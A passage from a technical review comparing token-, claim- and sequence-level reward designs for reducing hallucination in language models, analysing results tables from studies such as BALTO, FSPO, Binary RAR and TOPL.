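| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 65.3 | 77.7 | 48.7 | 63.9 |
| | Whole response | 66.8 | 75.8 | 51.6 | 64.7 |
| | Each sentence | 69.8 | 78.9 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
| | Each claim | 71.4 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 63.4 | 81.3 | 46.7 | 63.8 |
| | Whole response | 63.9 | 81.9 | 49.3 | 65.1 |
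| | Each sentence | 63.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 65.5 |
| | Each claim | 65.1 | 83.0 | 52.3 | 66.8 |

Claim rewards had the highest score in five of the six model and dataset combinations. On average, they scored 3.9 points above the whole-response reward with Llama and 1.7 points above it with Qwen. The whole-response reward improved on the untrained models by only 0.8 points with Llama and 1.3 with Qwen, so most of the gain came from placing rewards on individual claims. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only 256 HotpotQA and 191 SQuADv2 test questions.

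With claim rewards, Qwen's improvement also came with fewer answers and fewer correct facts. On biographies, it answered 59.3% of requests and produced 17.5 correct facts per response, compared with 65.4% and 20.2 with the whole-response reward, and 73.1% and 20.9 before training. This form of FactScore doesn't penalize short answers, so it doesn't account for the missing facts. The trade-off was smaller with Llama. On HotpotQA, it produced 6.2 correct facts with claim rewards, 3.6 with the whole-response reward and 4.6 before training, although it answered fewer of the biography requests.

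The choice of verifier mattered about as much as the granularity of the rewards. When Wen and colleagues replaced Qwen's self-assessment with verdicts from DeepSeekV2-Lite, the average score with claim rewards fell from 66.8 to 64.3. Whole-response rewards with self-assessment scored 65.1, so claim rewards can be less useful than whole-response rewards when their verifier is worse.

Li and Ng also isolated the effect of the credit rule by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO and with ordinary GRPO, using the same reward for answers and sentence factuality in both. FSPO scored higher than GRPO throughout training on a mathematics test and on HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the correct answer from two candidates. This suggests that flipping the advantage helps, but they present the results only as curves.

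Their main results are harder to interpret because they compare FSPO with untrained models:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The numbers are percentages of truthful or correct answers before and after training. The gains are large, but the training combined 2,000 factual questions with about 8,000 math problems and rewarded correct final answers as well as factual sentences. The Qwen base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%, so much of the improvement on the factual tests could come from better reasoning or from learning the answer format.

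*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison, although its reward is cruder. It trains models to answer factual questions from memory. Its method, CorVer, counts how often the subject and object of each sentence occur near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence gets −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is between 1 and 4, nothing if it is between 5 and 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. Every token also gets the response's reward for a correct final answer and a suitable format. The counts are a noisy guide to truth. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

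One ablation averages the sentence rewards into a single score for the response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 30.3% accuracy over five tests before training and 32.6% after training with only the answer and format rewards. Adding the averaged Wikipedia score raised accuracy to 35.5%, and assigning each score to its own sentence instead raised it to 37.7%. The averaged score therefore provided more than half of the gain from the Wikipedia counts, and assigning scores to individual sentences added the other 2.2 points.

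This result is encouraging for finer credit because even a noisy signal worked better on its own sentence, and all five tests improved. However, nearly half of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions and grades answers by word overlap, and each configuration had only one training run. Accuracy here measures the final answer, which can improve without much change in the rest of the text. The share of supported facts in the model's reasoning rose only from 83.7% before training to 85.0% after.

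Fan and colleagues also reran FSPO and RLFH on the same questions. FSPO raised average accuracy over the untrained model by 0.7 to 3.7 points for all four models, while RLFH lowered it for three of them. The comparison is unfair to RLFH, which is designed to balance truth and informativeness in longer answers. The test counts refusals as wrong, and the rerun replaced self-assessment with a fixed external verifier. Still, the results show that improvements from fine-grained rewards can depend on the task.

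### BALTO compared with sequence-level rewards

Li and colleagues compare BALTO with GRPO under their two sequence-level rewards, the strict verdict (binary) and the share of faithful claims (proportional). They also compare it with their own version of FSPO, which flips advantages on claims. All the methods train on fresh responses and use the same verifier.

Their tests use RAGTruth, FinLLM-Eval and ConFiQA. ConFiQA is a question-answering dataset whose documents contain facts deliberately changed to conflict with what a model has learned. As in the noise test, the combined score is faithfulness (the share of responses without hallucinations) multiplied by informativeness (the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response).

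| Dataset | Training | 8B faithful | 8B informative | 8B combined | 4B faithful | 4B informative | 4B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | Untrained | 68.2 | – | 68.2 | 80.3 | – | 80.3 |
| | Binary GRPO | 92.8 | 93.5 | 86.8 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 94.2 |
| | Proportional GRPO | 94.5 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 81.7 |
| | FSPO | 94.8 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 95.8 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| | BALTO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
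| RAGTruth | Untrained | 40.4 | – | 40.4 | 62.2 | – | 62.2 |
| | Binary GRPO | 89.8 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 89.8 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| | Proportional GRPO | 92.0 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 93.1 | 50.9 | 47.4 |
| | FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.1 | 87.3 | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| | BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| FinLLM-Eval | Untrained | 34.6 | – | 34.6 | 57.1 | – | 57.1 |
| | Binary GRPO | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 | 82.0 | 23.3 | 19.1 |
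| | Proportional GRPO | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 78.2 | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| | FSPO | 59.4 | 82.0 | 48.7 | 77.4 | 42.9 | 33.2 |
| | BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 | 88.7 | 42.1 | 37.3 |

The models are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. BALTO has the highest faithfulness and combined score of any trained model in all six cases. It beats the better of the two sequence-level rewards by 1.0 to 6.7 points on the combined score, with an average of 3.8. FSPO is more informative than BALTO in every case but less faithful, which matches the positive net credit in the 100-token example.

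On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, switching from the binary to the proportional reward improved the combined score much more than switching from the proportional reward to BALTO. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, the score was 49.9 with the binary reward, 67.9 with the proportional reward and 70.0 with BALTO. Most of BALTO's advantage over the binary reward on these datasets therefore doesn't require token-level credit. Chen and colleagues' more lenient verdict may not share the binary reward's weakness. With Qwen3-4B on ConFiQA, however, the binary reward did far better than the proportional one.

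Some of the leads are also very small. Every FinLLM-Eval percentage in the table is consistent with a test set of 133 questions. If the set is that size, 123 responses from Qwen3-8B were faithful with BALTO (92.5%) and 122 with the proportional reward (91.7%). BALTO's lead in informativeness was 77 responses to 68. With Qwen3-4B, BALTO had a larger lead in faithfulness, 118 to 104, but slightly fewer sufficiently informative responses, 56 to 58.

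The ranking also holds for Llama-3.1-8B. BALTO's combined score is 17.9 points higher than the proportional reward's on RAGTruth (66.8 versus 48.9), but only 1.1 points higher on FinLLM-Eval (48.4 versus 47.3).

### Did BALTO make the smaller model better?

With Qwen3-4B, the untrained model has a higher combined score than BALTO on both RAGTruth (62.2 versus 53.3) and FinLLM-Eval (57.1 versus 37.3). At face value, every reinforcement-learning method made the model worse on these datasets.

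However, the scoring favours the untrained model because each of its responses is compared with itself, which makes its informativeness 100% by definition. A fresh sample from the same model would score lower. Of two responses drawn from the same model, either is equally likely to have more claims, so the chance that the second has at least as many as the first is 50% plus half the tie rate. If 20% of pairs tied, the untrained model's informativeness would be 60%, its combined scores would fall to about 37.3 on RAGTruth and 34.3 on FinLLM-Eval, and BALTO would lead on both. To stay ahead, the untrained model would need ties in at least about 71% of pairs on RAGTruth and 31% on FinLLM-Eval.

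By the same reasoning, 50% is a better baseline for informativeness, and a value below it means that the trained model tends to write fewer claims than before. BALTO scores 42.1% with Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, so that model probably did write fewer claims after training. The binary reward's 21.3% and 23.3% with the same model show a much stronger effect. BALTO's figures on RAGTruth show no sign of such a loss with either model.

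The claim count also penalises a model for dropping errors. If an untrained response makes eight true claims and two false ones, the reference count is ten, so a trained response that keeps only the eight true claims fails the test.

Li and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, choose the better of two responses. BALTO did at least as well as the other reinforcement-learning methods in 11 of 12 comparisons, if a win rate below 50% counts as a loss for the other method. But the judge could declare a tie, which counts as a non-win for the other method, so FSPO's 46.6% win rate against BALTO in one comparison could mean that neither was clearly better. Ties can't explain the one comparison BALTO lost, on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-4B, where the judge preferred the proportional reward's responses 57.7% of the time. BALTO has the higher combined score there, so the two measures rank the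 models differently.

The verifier is another reason for caution, because the faithfulness scores come from the same model that provided the training rewards. ConFiQA offers an independent check, which uses fixed rules to look for the expected answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{P_c - P_o + 100}{2}$$

Here $P_c$ is the percentage of responses that match the answer in the altered document, and $P_o$ is the percentage that match the original fact. With Qwen3-8B, BALTO scored 80.2, against 74.4 for the proportional reward and 70.6 for the untrained model. These scores support the claim that BALTO improves faithfulness.

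With Qwen3-4B, BALTO's accuracy was only 38.6, so responses matched the original fact 22.8 percentage points more often than the document's answer. Yet the verifier found no hallucination in 99.0% of the responses. Responses that mention both answers might explain part of this conflict, since the rules exclude them from $P_c$. Otherwise, the verifier must be accepting many answers that contradict the document.

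A model trained and tested on splits of the same dataset can also learn what the verifier accepts on that kind of question. BALTO-trained Qwen3-8B was more faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 on ConFiQA (97.5% vs. 92.9%) and RAGTruth (98.4% vs. 96.3%), though not on FinLLM-Eval. An 8-billion-parameter model probably isn't more faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 in general, so its higher scores look more like the effect of specialised training.

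### Granularity or the design of the credit?

Li and colleagues varied the credit for faithful tokens while keeping the penalty for wrong ones at −1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. The second column is the average credit that a factual token would get in the earlier response with 3 wrong and 60 faithful tokens.

| Credit for each faithful token | Average credit in the example | Faithful | Informative | Combined |
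|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Half of BALTO's | −0.02 | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| BALTO's | 0 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Twice BALTO's | +0.05 | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | +0.24 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1 | +0.90 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |

GRPO with the proportional reward scores 46.9, higher than four of these six token-level designs, although all of them use the same precise labels. Halving the compensation lowers the score by 15.6 points, more than twice BALTO's lead over the proportional reward. Without the compensation, BALTO also scores below the proportional reward on the other two datasets, with 84.2 against 90.0 on ConFiQA and 55.0 against 67.9 on RAGTruth.

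This is probably because compensation changes the incentive to make a claim at all. When the model chooses between a right and a wrong figure, penalising the wrong one and rewarding the right one push in the same direction on average, because a constant added to both options cancels out. When it chooses between stating a fact and writing something neutral, the constant doesn't cancel out, because only the factual tokens receive it. Without compensation, factual tokens have negative credit on average and neutral tokens have none, so the model learns to assert less. With a fixed reward of 1, almost any additional claim increases the expected reward, so the model asserts more and makes more errors. BALTO's rule sets the average credit of factual tokens to zero within each response that contains both kinds of token.

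This explains the pattern in informativeness fairly well, but not why faithfulness also drops without compensation, from 92.5% to 78.2%. That drop is unexpected because a model that makes fewer claims should have fewer chances to be wrong.

Li and colleagues use the fixed rewards as a stand-in for RLFH, but these rewards omit much of what makes RLFH work. RLFH has a separate reward for informativeness, and PPO subtracts the value model's predicted reward, so a routine true claim receives little credit. The scores of 25.3 and 38.4 are therefore evidence against fixed positive advantages in GRPO, not against RLFH.

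Penalising every token of a hallucinated claim instead of only the wrong ones reduced the combined score from 53.6 to 38.6. This change probably altered the strength of the training signal as well as its precision, so the lower score is not clear evidence that finer labels are better. For example, if a 15-token claim contains 3 wrong tokens, penalising the whole claim raises the total penalty from 3 to 15, and under BALTO's rule the compensation for each of 60 faithful tokens rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Li and colleagues would need to scale the credits back down to separate the two effects.

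The score of 38.6 is also below the 46.9 of the proportional reward, which doesn't indicate where the errors are. BALTO and proportional GRPO differ in several ways besides granularity. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, and it learns from responses without errors, which BALTO ignores. Fan and colleagues' control, which averages the local rewards over the response, can't isolate the effect of granularity here because BALTO's credits normally add up to zero, so averaging them would leave no signal. A better test would give GRPO's proportional advantage only to factual tokens, then flip or rescale it on the wrong ones in separate steps. Li and colleagues' version of FSPO comes close to the flipping step. With Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, it raised the combined score only from 46.9 to 48.7, while faithfulness fell from 91.7% to 59.4%.

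## When does one verdict on the whole output work well?

One verdict on the whole output can work well when a model answers from memory, because it is often best to leave out an uncertain fact. The main evidence is Binary RAR, a binary retrieval-augmented reward that Chen and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It reduced hallucination more than a graded reward did, with less damage to answer quality.

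Both rewards in that comparison are sequence-level, so the study compares binary with graded scoring and doesn't test token-level credit. (Chen and colleagues call the graded reward "dense", but here that means it can take many values, not that it covers every token.)

### Binary RAR and its results

The reward $r$ is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise. Omissions don't count as errors, and "I don't know" earns 1 because it contradicts nothing. Chen and colleagues train with GRPO on fact-seeking requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sample eight responses per prompt. They set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, to 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B.

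The graded alternative is VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports.

| Model | Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| | VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| | VeriScore reward | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
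| | Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

Long-form hallucination is the percentage of wrong claims, averaged over biographies and WildHallucination, a set of questions about people, places and other entities. Short-form hallucination is the percentage of wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate for open-ended answers, with a language model as the judge.

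Binary RAR's biggest advantages with Qwen3-8B are in short answers and AlpacaEval. Its long-form lead comes almost entirely from biographies, where 45.8% of claims were wrong, compared with 51.7% for VeriScore. On WildHallucination the two rewards were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini graded the outputs, while Qwen3-32B was the verifier during training, so the results don't simply reflect training on the graders' own judgments.

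A single score helps only if it measures factuality. When Chen and colleagues rewarded general quality, as rated by a language model, Qwen3-8B's long-form hallucination rose to 65.4%. Sampling new outputs during training also seems to matter. DPO on fixed pairs chosen by VeriScore reduced long-form hallucination only to 53.4%, while reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward reduced it to 40.6%.

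### What did the model learn to do?

On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know". The table shows percentages of all questions for Qwen3-8B, partly calculated from the error rates and accuracies that Chen and colleagues report.

| Questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Untrained | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| | Binary RAR | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
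| GPQA | Untrained | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

The model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. If it had abstained on the same number of questions at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen to about 10% on PopQA and 36% on GPQA. The actual shares were 18% and 44.2%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to make its best guess, its accuracy on both datasets was slightly higher than before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

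The reward alone doesn't explain this selectivity, because a model that said "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score. The drift penalty gives the model a reason to keep answering. The output probabilities that best balance the expected reward against this penalty are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the formula that underlies DPO. With a binary reward, it multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. At $\beta = 0.001$ that factor is so large that failing responses practically disappear. What remains is the original model's own distribution, restricted to responses that pass.

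Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 35% and abstains 5%. Removing the wrong answers leaves it correct 92% of the time and abstaining 8%. If it starts at 2% correct, 93% wrong and 5% abstaining, it ends up correct 29% of the time and abstaining 71%. The ideal solution therefore keeps answering questions the model usually gets right and mostly abstains on those it usually gets wrong.

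Real training only approximates this solution. No verdict is available on a new question, so the model has to rely on its own uncertainty to estimate which of its answers would pass. This strategy also requires that the original model sometimes abstains, since the formula cannot raise a probability of zero.

### The pressure towards brevity

Under a strict verdict, each additional claim that could be wrong makes a response less likely to pass. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a response with 30 claims is entirely correct about 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims about 49% of the time. The expected share of correct claims is 95% in both cases, so a reward based on that share would not favour the shorter response.

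After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was wrong. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have left about 4 correct ones. The model's AlpacaEval answers also became shorter, yet its win rate without the length correction stayed at about 59%.

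This kind of brevity is useful, but it can go too far. In an ablation with the drift penalty $\beta$ set to 0.001, the model collapsed into short, uninformative answers, which rarely contain errors, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented the collapse. Chen and colleagues don't name the model, but it was almost certainly Qwen3-4B, because in the main experiments they chose 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B without a collapse. A drift penalty that works for one model can therefore be too weak for another.

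A collapse isn't expected at the optimum. If the original model wrote 14-claim and 30-claim responses equally often, and they passed at the rates above, about 69% of responses at the optimum would be short. But training may produce a model that gets a high reward in an easier way, such as answering every request vaguely, and a weak penalty does little to discourage this.

Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of their general-ability benchmarks fell by more than 10%. This is a sensible precaution, but because they used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop and to show that ability was preserved, the reported scores are probably somewhat better than a user would get by training for a fixed time.

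### What graded rewards encourage

A reward based on the share of correct claims can encourage padding, because adding a claim raises the expected score whenever that claim is more likely to be right than the average one. If 14 of 20 claims are correct, adding a trivially true one raises the score from 0.70 to about 0.71. A strict verdict gives no credit for this padding. Graded rewards can also encourage omission, because dropping the least reliable claims raises the score.

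A small difference in scores can have a large effect when the drift penalty is weak. By the formula above, at $\beta = 0.001$, the probability of a response that scores 0.95 grows by a factor of $e^{50}$ relative to one that scores 0.90. Training therefore favours the kind of response that scores highest, even if the original model would almost never write it. A binary reward gives a detailed correct response and a bland correct response the same score, so their relative probability stays as it was in the original model.

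Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered such padding when they trained with VeriScore. (They are a separate team from the one behind Binary RAR, and a version of their paper had already appeared in 2025.) When they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it said only that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they extended the reward to

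$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the original model's}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number. The second term rewards detail, and the third gives a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

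| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and the win rate compares each model's answers with the untrained model's. The relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. The detail term made the answers longer but lowered the win rate, so the main model omits it.

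The second trained row is a little surprising, because at $\lambda=0.01$ the difference between 30 and 38 supported claims changes the reward by only about 0.002. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of the gap.

Judging relevance doesn't directly measure what an answer leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address omissions with a checklist for each question. (Again, this isn't the team that developed BALTO.) They sample the original model eight times, check its claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. The reward combines three scores:

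- the share of checklist items that the response states correctly
- how often the response is right when it addresses a checklist item
- the average truthfulness of all its claims, estimated by a small reward model.

They also add smaller terms for general quality, format and length. With Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weights of the three factual scores had large effects:

| Factual reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
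|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist scores only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| All three | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that require long answers. Recall measures how many correct facts an answer contains relative to a fixed target. Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall, so losing content isn't specific to binary rewards. Combining the scores improved precision without reducing recall, but precision remained well below its level with the truthfulness reward alone.

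Like Binary RAR, this method is sequence-level, but its checklist can penalise omissions, which token labels miss. The checklist covers only what the original model generated in eight attempts, so it still misses facts that the model rarely mentions.

### Was binary scoring the reason?

Chen and colleagues tried three other rewards to find out why Binary RAR preserved answer quality. One made VeriScore binary by giving 1 to responses that scored above 0.5. Another used the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, instead of the share it supported. The third had the same verifier rate the whole response from 0 to 10. All three produced lower AlpacaEval scores than Binary RAR, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward should both be binary and judge the whole response.

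The comparison with the 0-to-10 rating is the best evidence that binary scoring helps, because both methods use the same verifier and check the whole response. The thresholded VeriScore is weaker evidence on whether claim-by-claim checking is a problem, because it accepts responses with nearly half their claims unsupported. A closer test would check each claim separately and give a score of 1 only if all of them pass.

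The main comparison may also have been unfair to graded rewards, because the graded baseline that binary RAR beat may have lacked the most important safeguard, a relevance term. Chen and colleagues don't mention one when they describe this baseline, which uses VeriScore. With it, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar drop in win rate without a relevance term, and adding one solved the problem in their experiments.

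The treatment of abstention could also explain some of the difference on short questions. In the formula from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a response with no claims gets a factual score of 0, the same as one whose only claim is false. Binary RAR gives a response with no claims a score of 1. This difference is separate from the choice between binary and graded scoring, because a graded reward could also give full marks for abstaining.

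### Why did the graded reward do better in the BALTO experiments?

In the BALTO experiments, the proportional reward beat the binary one on the combined score in five of six cases, mainly because models trained with the binary reward made too few claims. This seems to contradict the results for Binary RAR, but the two studies differ in several ways.

The most obvious difference is in the tasks. About 21 of the 30 claims in Qwen3-8B's original biographies were wrong, so the model could remove half of its claims without losing much. Li and colleagues gave their models the source documents, and most of what the models wrote was already correct, so removing claims mainly removes correct content. It is better to reread the document and correct the error, which a model answering from memory can't do.

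Binary RAR's verifier is also more lenient, because it rejects only contradictions, and this reduces the pressure towards brevity. Suppose again that 5% of claims are wrong, but that the verifier detects only a third of these errors. A response with 30 claims would then pass about 60% of the time, and one with 14 claims about 79% of the time. The shorter response would be only 1.3 times as likely to pass, compared with 2.3 times if the verifier detected every error.

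The drift penalty may matter even more. Li and colleagues' GRPO objective, as written, doesn't contain one. Chen and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 was too weak to stop one of their models from collapsing into short answers, so it is unsurprising that a model trained without a penalty would lose claims. The proportional reward was used with the same objective, but it creates less pressure towards brevity.

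The disagreement may come partly from measurement, since BALTO's informativeness score counts false claims as well as true ones. Binary RAR's biographies would score very badly on it because they contain 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, even though they contain almost as many correct ones.

Each of these explanations is plausible, but the two studies can't show how much each contributes. A good first step would be to train on RAGTruth with a binary reward, with and without a drift penalty. Counting only correct claims would also show how much useful content the binary reward removed.

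### Both rewards as baselines in a later study

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) compared both rewards with a new method on five models. Its VeriScore reward included the detail and relevance terms. The overall score combines precision with recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a typical number for the dataset, capped at 1. The values are averages over five long-form benchmarks.

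| Model | Untrained, overall | VeriScore, overall | Binary RAR, overall | Untrained, precision | VeriScore, precision | Binary RAR, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

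The two rewards are never more than 0.7 points apart on the overall score, which fits the suspicion that a graded reward with a relevance term can match a binary one. However, neither reward changed precision by more than 2.5 points, so the experiment may have trained the models too little to reveal a difference. The large gains for the Llama models came from recall. Those models also first went through SFT to learn to reason before answering, which may have contributed to the gains.

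In Chen and colleagues' original study, Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in Luo and colleagues' version precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The studies used different training prompts and graders, but grading alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Luo and colleagues give the formulas for both baselines but not the strength of the drift penalty, and too strong a penalty could easily account for the weak effect. Binary RAR's large gains therefore still need an independent replication.

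A baseline trained to abstain did much worse than models trained with either reward. With Qwen3-8B, its overall score was 30.2, less than half the untrained model's score. Refusing a whole request makes sense for a question with a single answer, but refusing to write a biography also omits the facts the model could have stated correctly. In long answers, it is better to remove only the uncertain claims.

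Luo and colleagues' own method, calibration-aware generation, teaches the model to do this explicitly. They label each step of the model's reasoning reliable or unreliable, according to the share of its claims that the evidence supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step. Finally, SFT trains the model to write the reasoning, the reliability labels and the revised answer.

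After this training, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 and its recall fell from 79.4 to 73.1, for an overall score of 69.1. Further training on Qwen3-14B's predictions for the 8B model's own outputs raised the overall score to 70.6. The method beat both sequence-level rewards on all five models, but it differs from them in its training algorithm and its use of GPT-5's rewriting, as well as in its finer labels.

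An ablation comes closer to testing the labels. When Luo and colleagues removed the reliability labels from the reasoning but kept the revised answers, the overall score fell from 73.1 to 69.7 with Qwen3-14B and from 71.8 to 67.8 with Llama-3.1-8B. Labeling which steps are reliable therefore seems to help the model beyond what it learns from the revised answers.

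## Which granularity generalises better across datasets and tasks?

Models trained with token-level labels usually make fewer errors on new datasets than models trained with sequence-level labels. But their advantage is often just as large on data like their training data, so finer labels may improve the model overall without helping it generalise better. There is less evidence about new tasks.

If one method scores 90 on familiar data and 80 on new data, while another scores 75 and 74, the first is the better choice for new data even though its score drops more. Li and colleagues trained and tested BALTO on splits of the same datasets, so their results don't show how well it performs on new data or how much its score drops.

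### From FAVA to 11 other datasets

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their method, TOPL, trains a model to classify each token of a summary as correct or corrupted. They trained on FAVA and had each model summarise up to 300 documents from each of 11 datasets in AggreFact, a collection for studying factual errors in summaries. A verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how well the source document supported it.

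They also built a counterpart, sequence-level off-policy labelling (SOPL), which learns one label per summary, 0 for a corrupted summary and 1 for its unaltered version. The table gives average scores on held-out FAVA documents and on the new datasets.

| Method | Correctness label | FAVA, Qwen3-8B | FAVA, Llama-3.1-8B | FAVA, Gemma-3-4B | New, Qwen3-8B | New, Llama-3.1-8B | New, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
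| TOPL | One per token | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| TLDR | One per token | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.783 | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| Unlikelihood | One per token | 0.838 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| SFT | None | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | One preference per pair | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Token-Level DPO | One preference per pair | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.830 | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.789 |
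| SOPL | One per summary | 0.812 | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |

On the new datasets, TOPL scores 0.029 higher than SOPL with Qwen, 0.048 higher with Llama and 0.024 higher with Gemma. If the score roughly equals the share of supported sentences, TOPL's summaries contain 13% to 26% fewer unsupported sentences than SOPL's.

Averaged over the three models, the three methods that use token labels score highest on the new datasets (0.858, 0.846 and 0.844), followed by SFT (0.843) and the three that use sequence labels (0.839, 0.825 and 0.816). This pattern does not hold on FAVA, where DPO comes second and TLDR second to last. The contrast is probably the best evidence in these results that token labels help particularly on unfamiliar documents, although several of the differences are tiny.

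But token labels don't guarantee a good result. With Qwen, unlikelihood training scores below SFT, DPO and SOPL on the new datasets, although with Llama it scores slightly above TOPL. The methods that Huang and colleagues call token-level score between 0.806 and 0.873 with Qwen, a spread more than twice the gap between TOPL and SOPL. The lowest-scoring of these, Token-Level DPO, has no token-level correctness labels, but excluding it still leaves a spread of 0.036, which is larger than that gap. The choice of objective therefore matters at least as much as the choice between token and sequence labels.

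### How much of the gap comes from granularity?

TOPL and SOPL also differ in which layers they train. With Qwen and Gemma, SOPL trains the last six layers and TOPL does not. This probably hurts SOPL, because Huang and colleagues found that training the final layers in TOPL helped little or made it worse.

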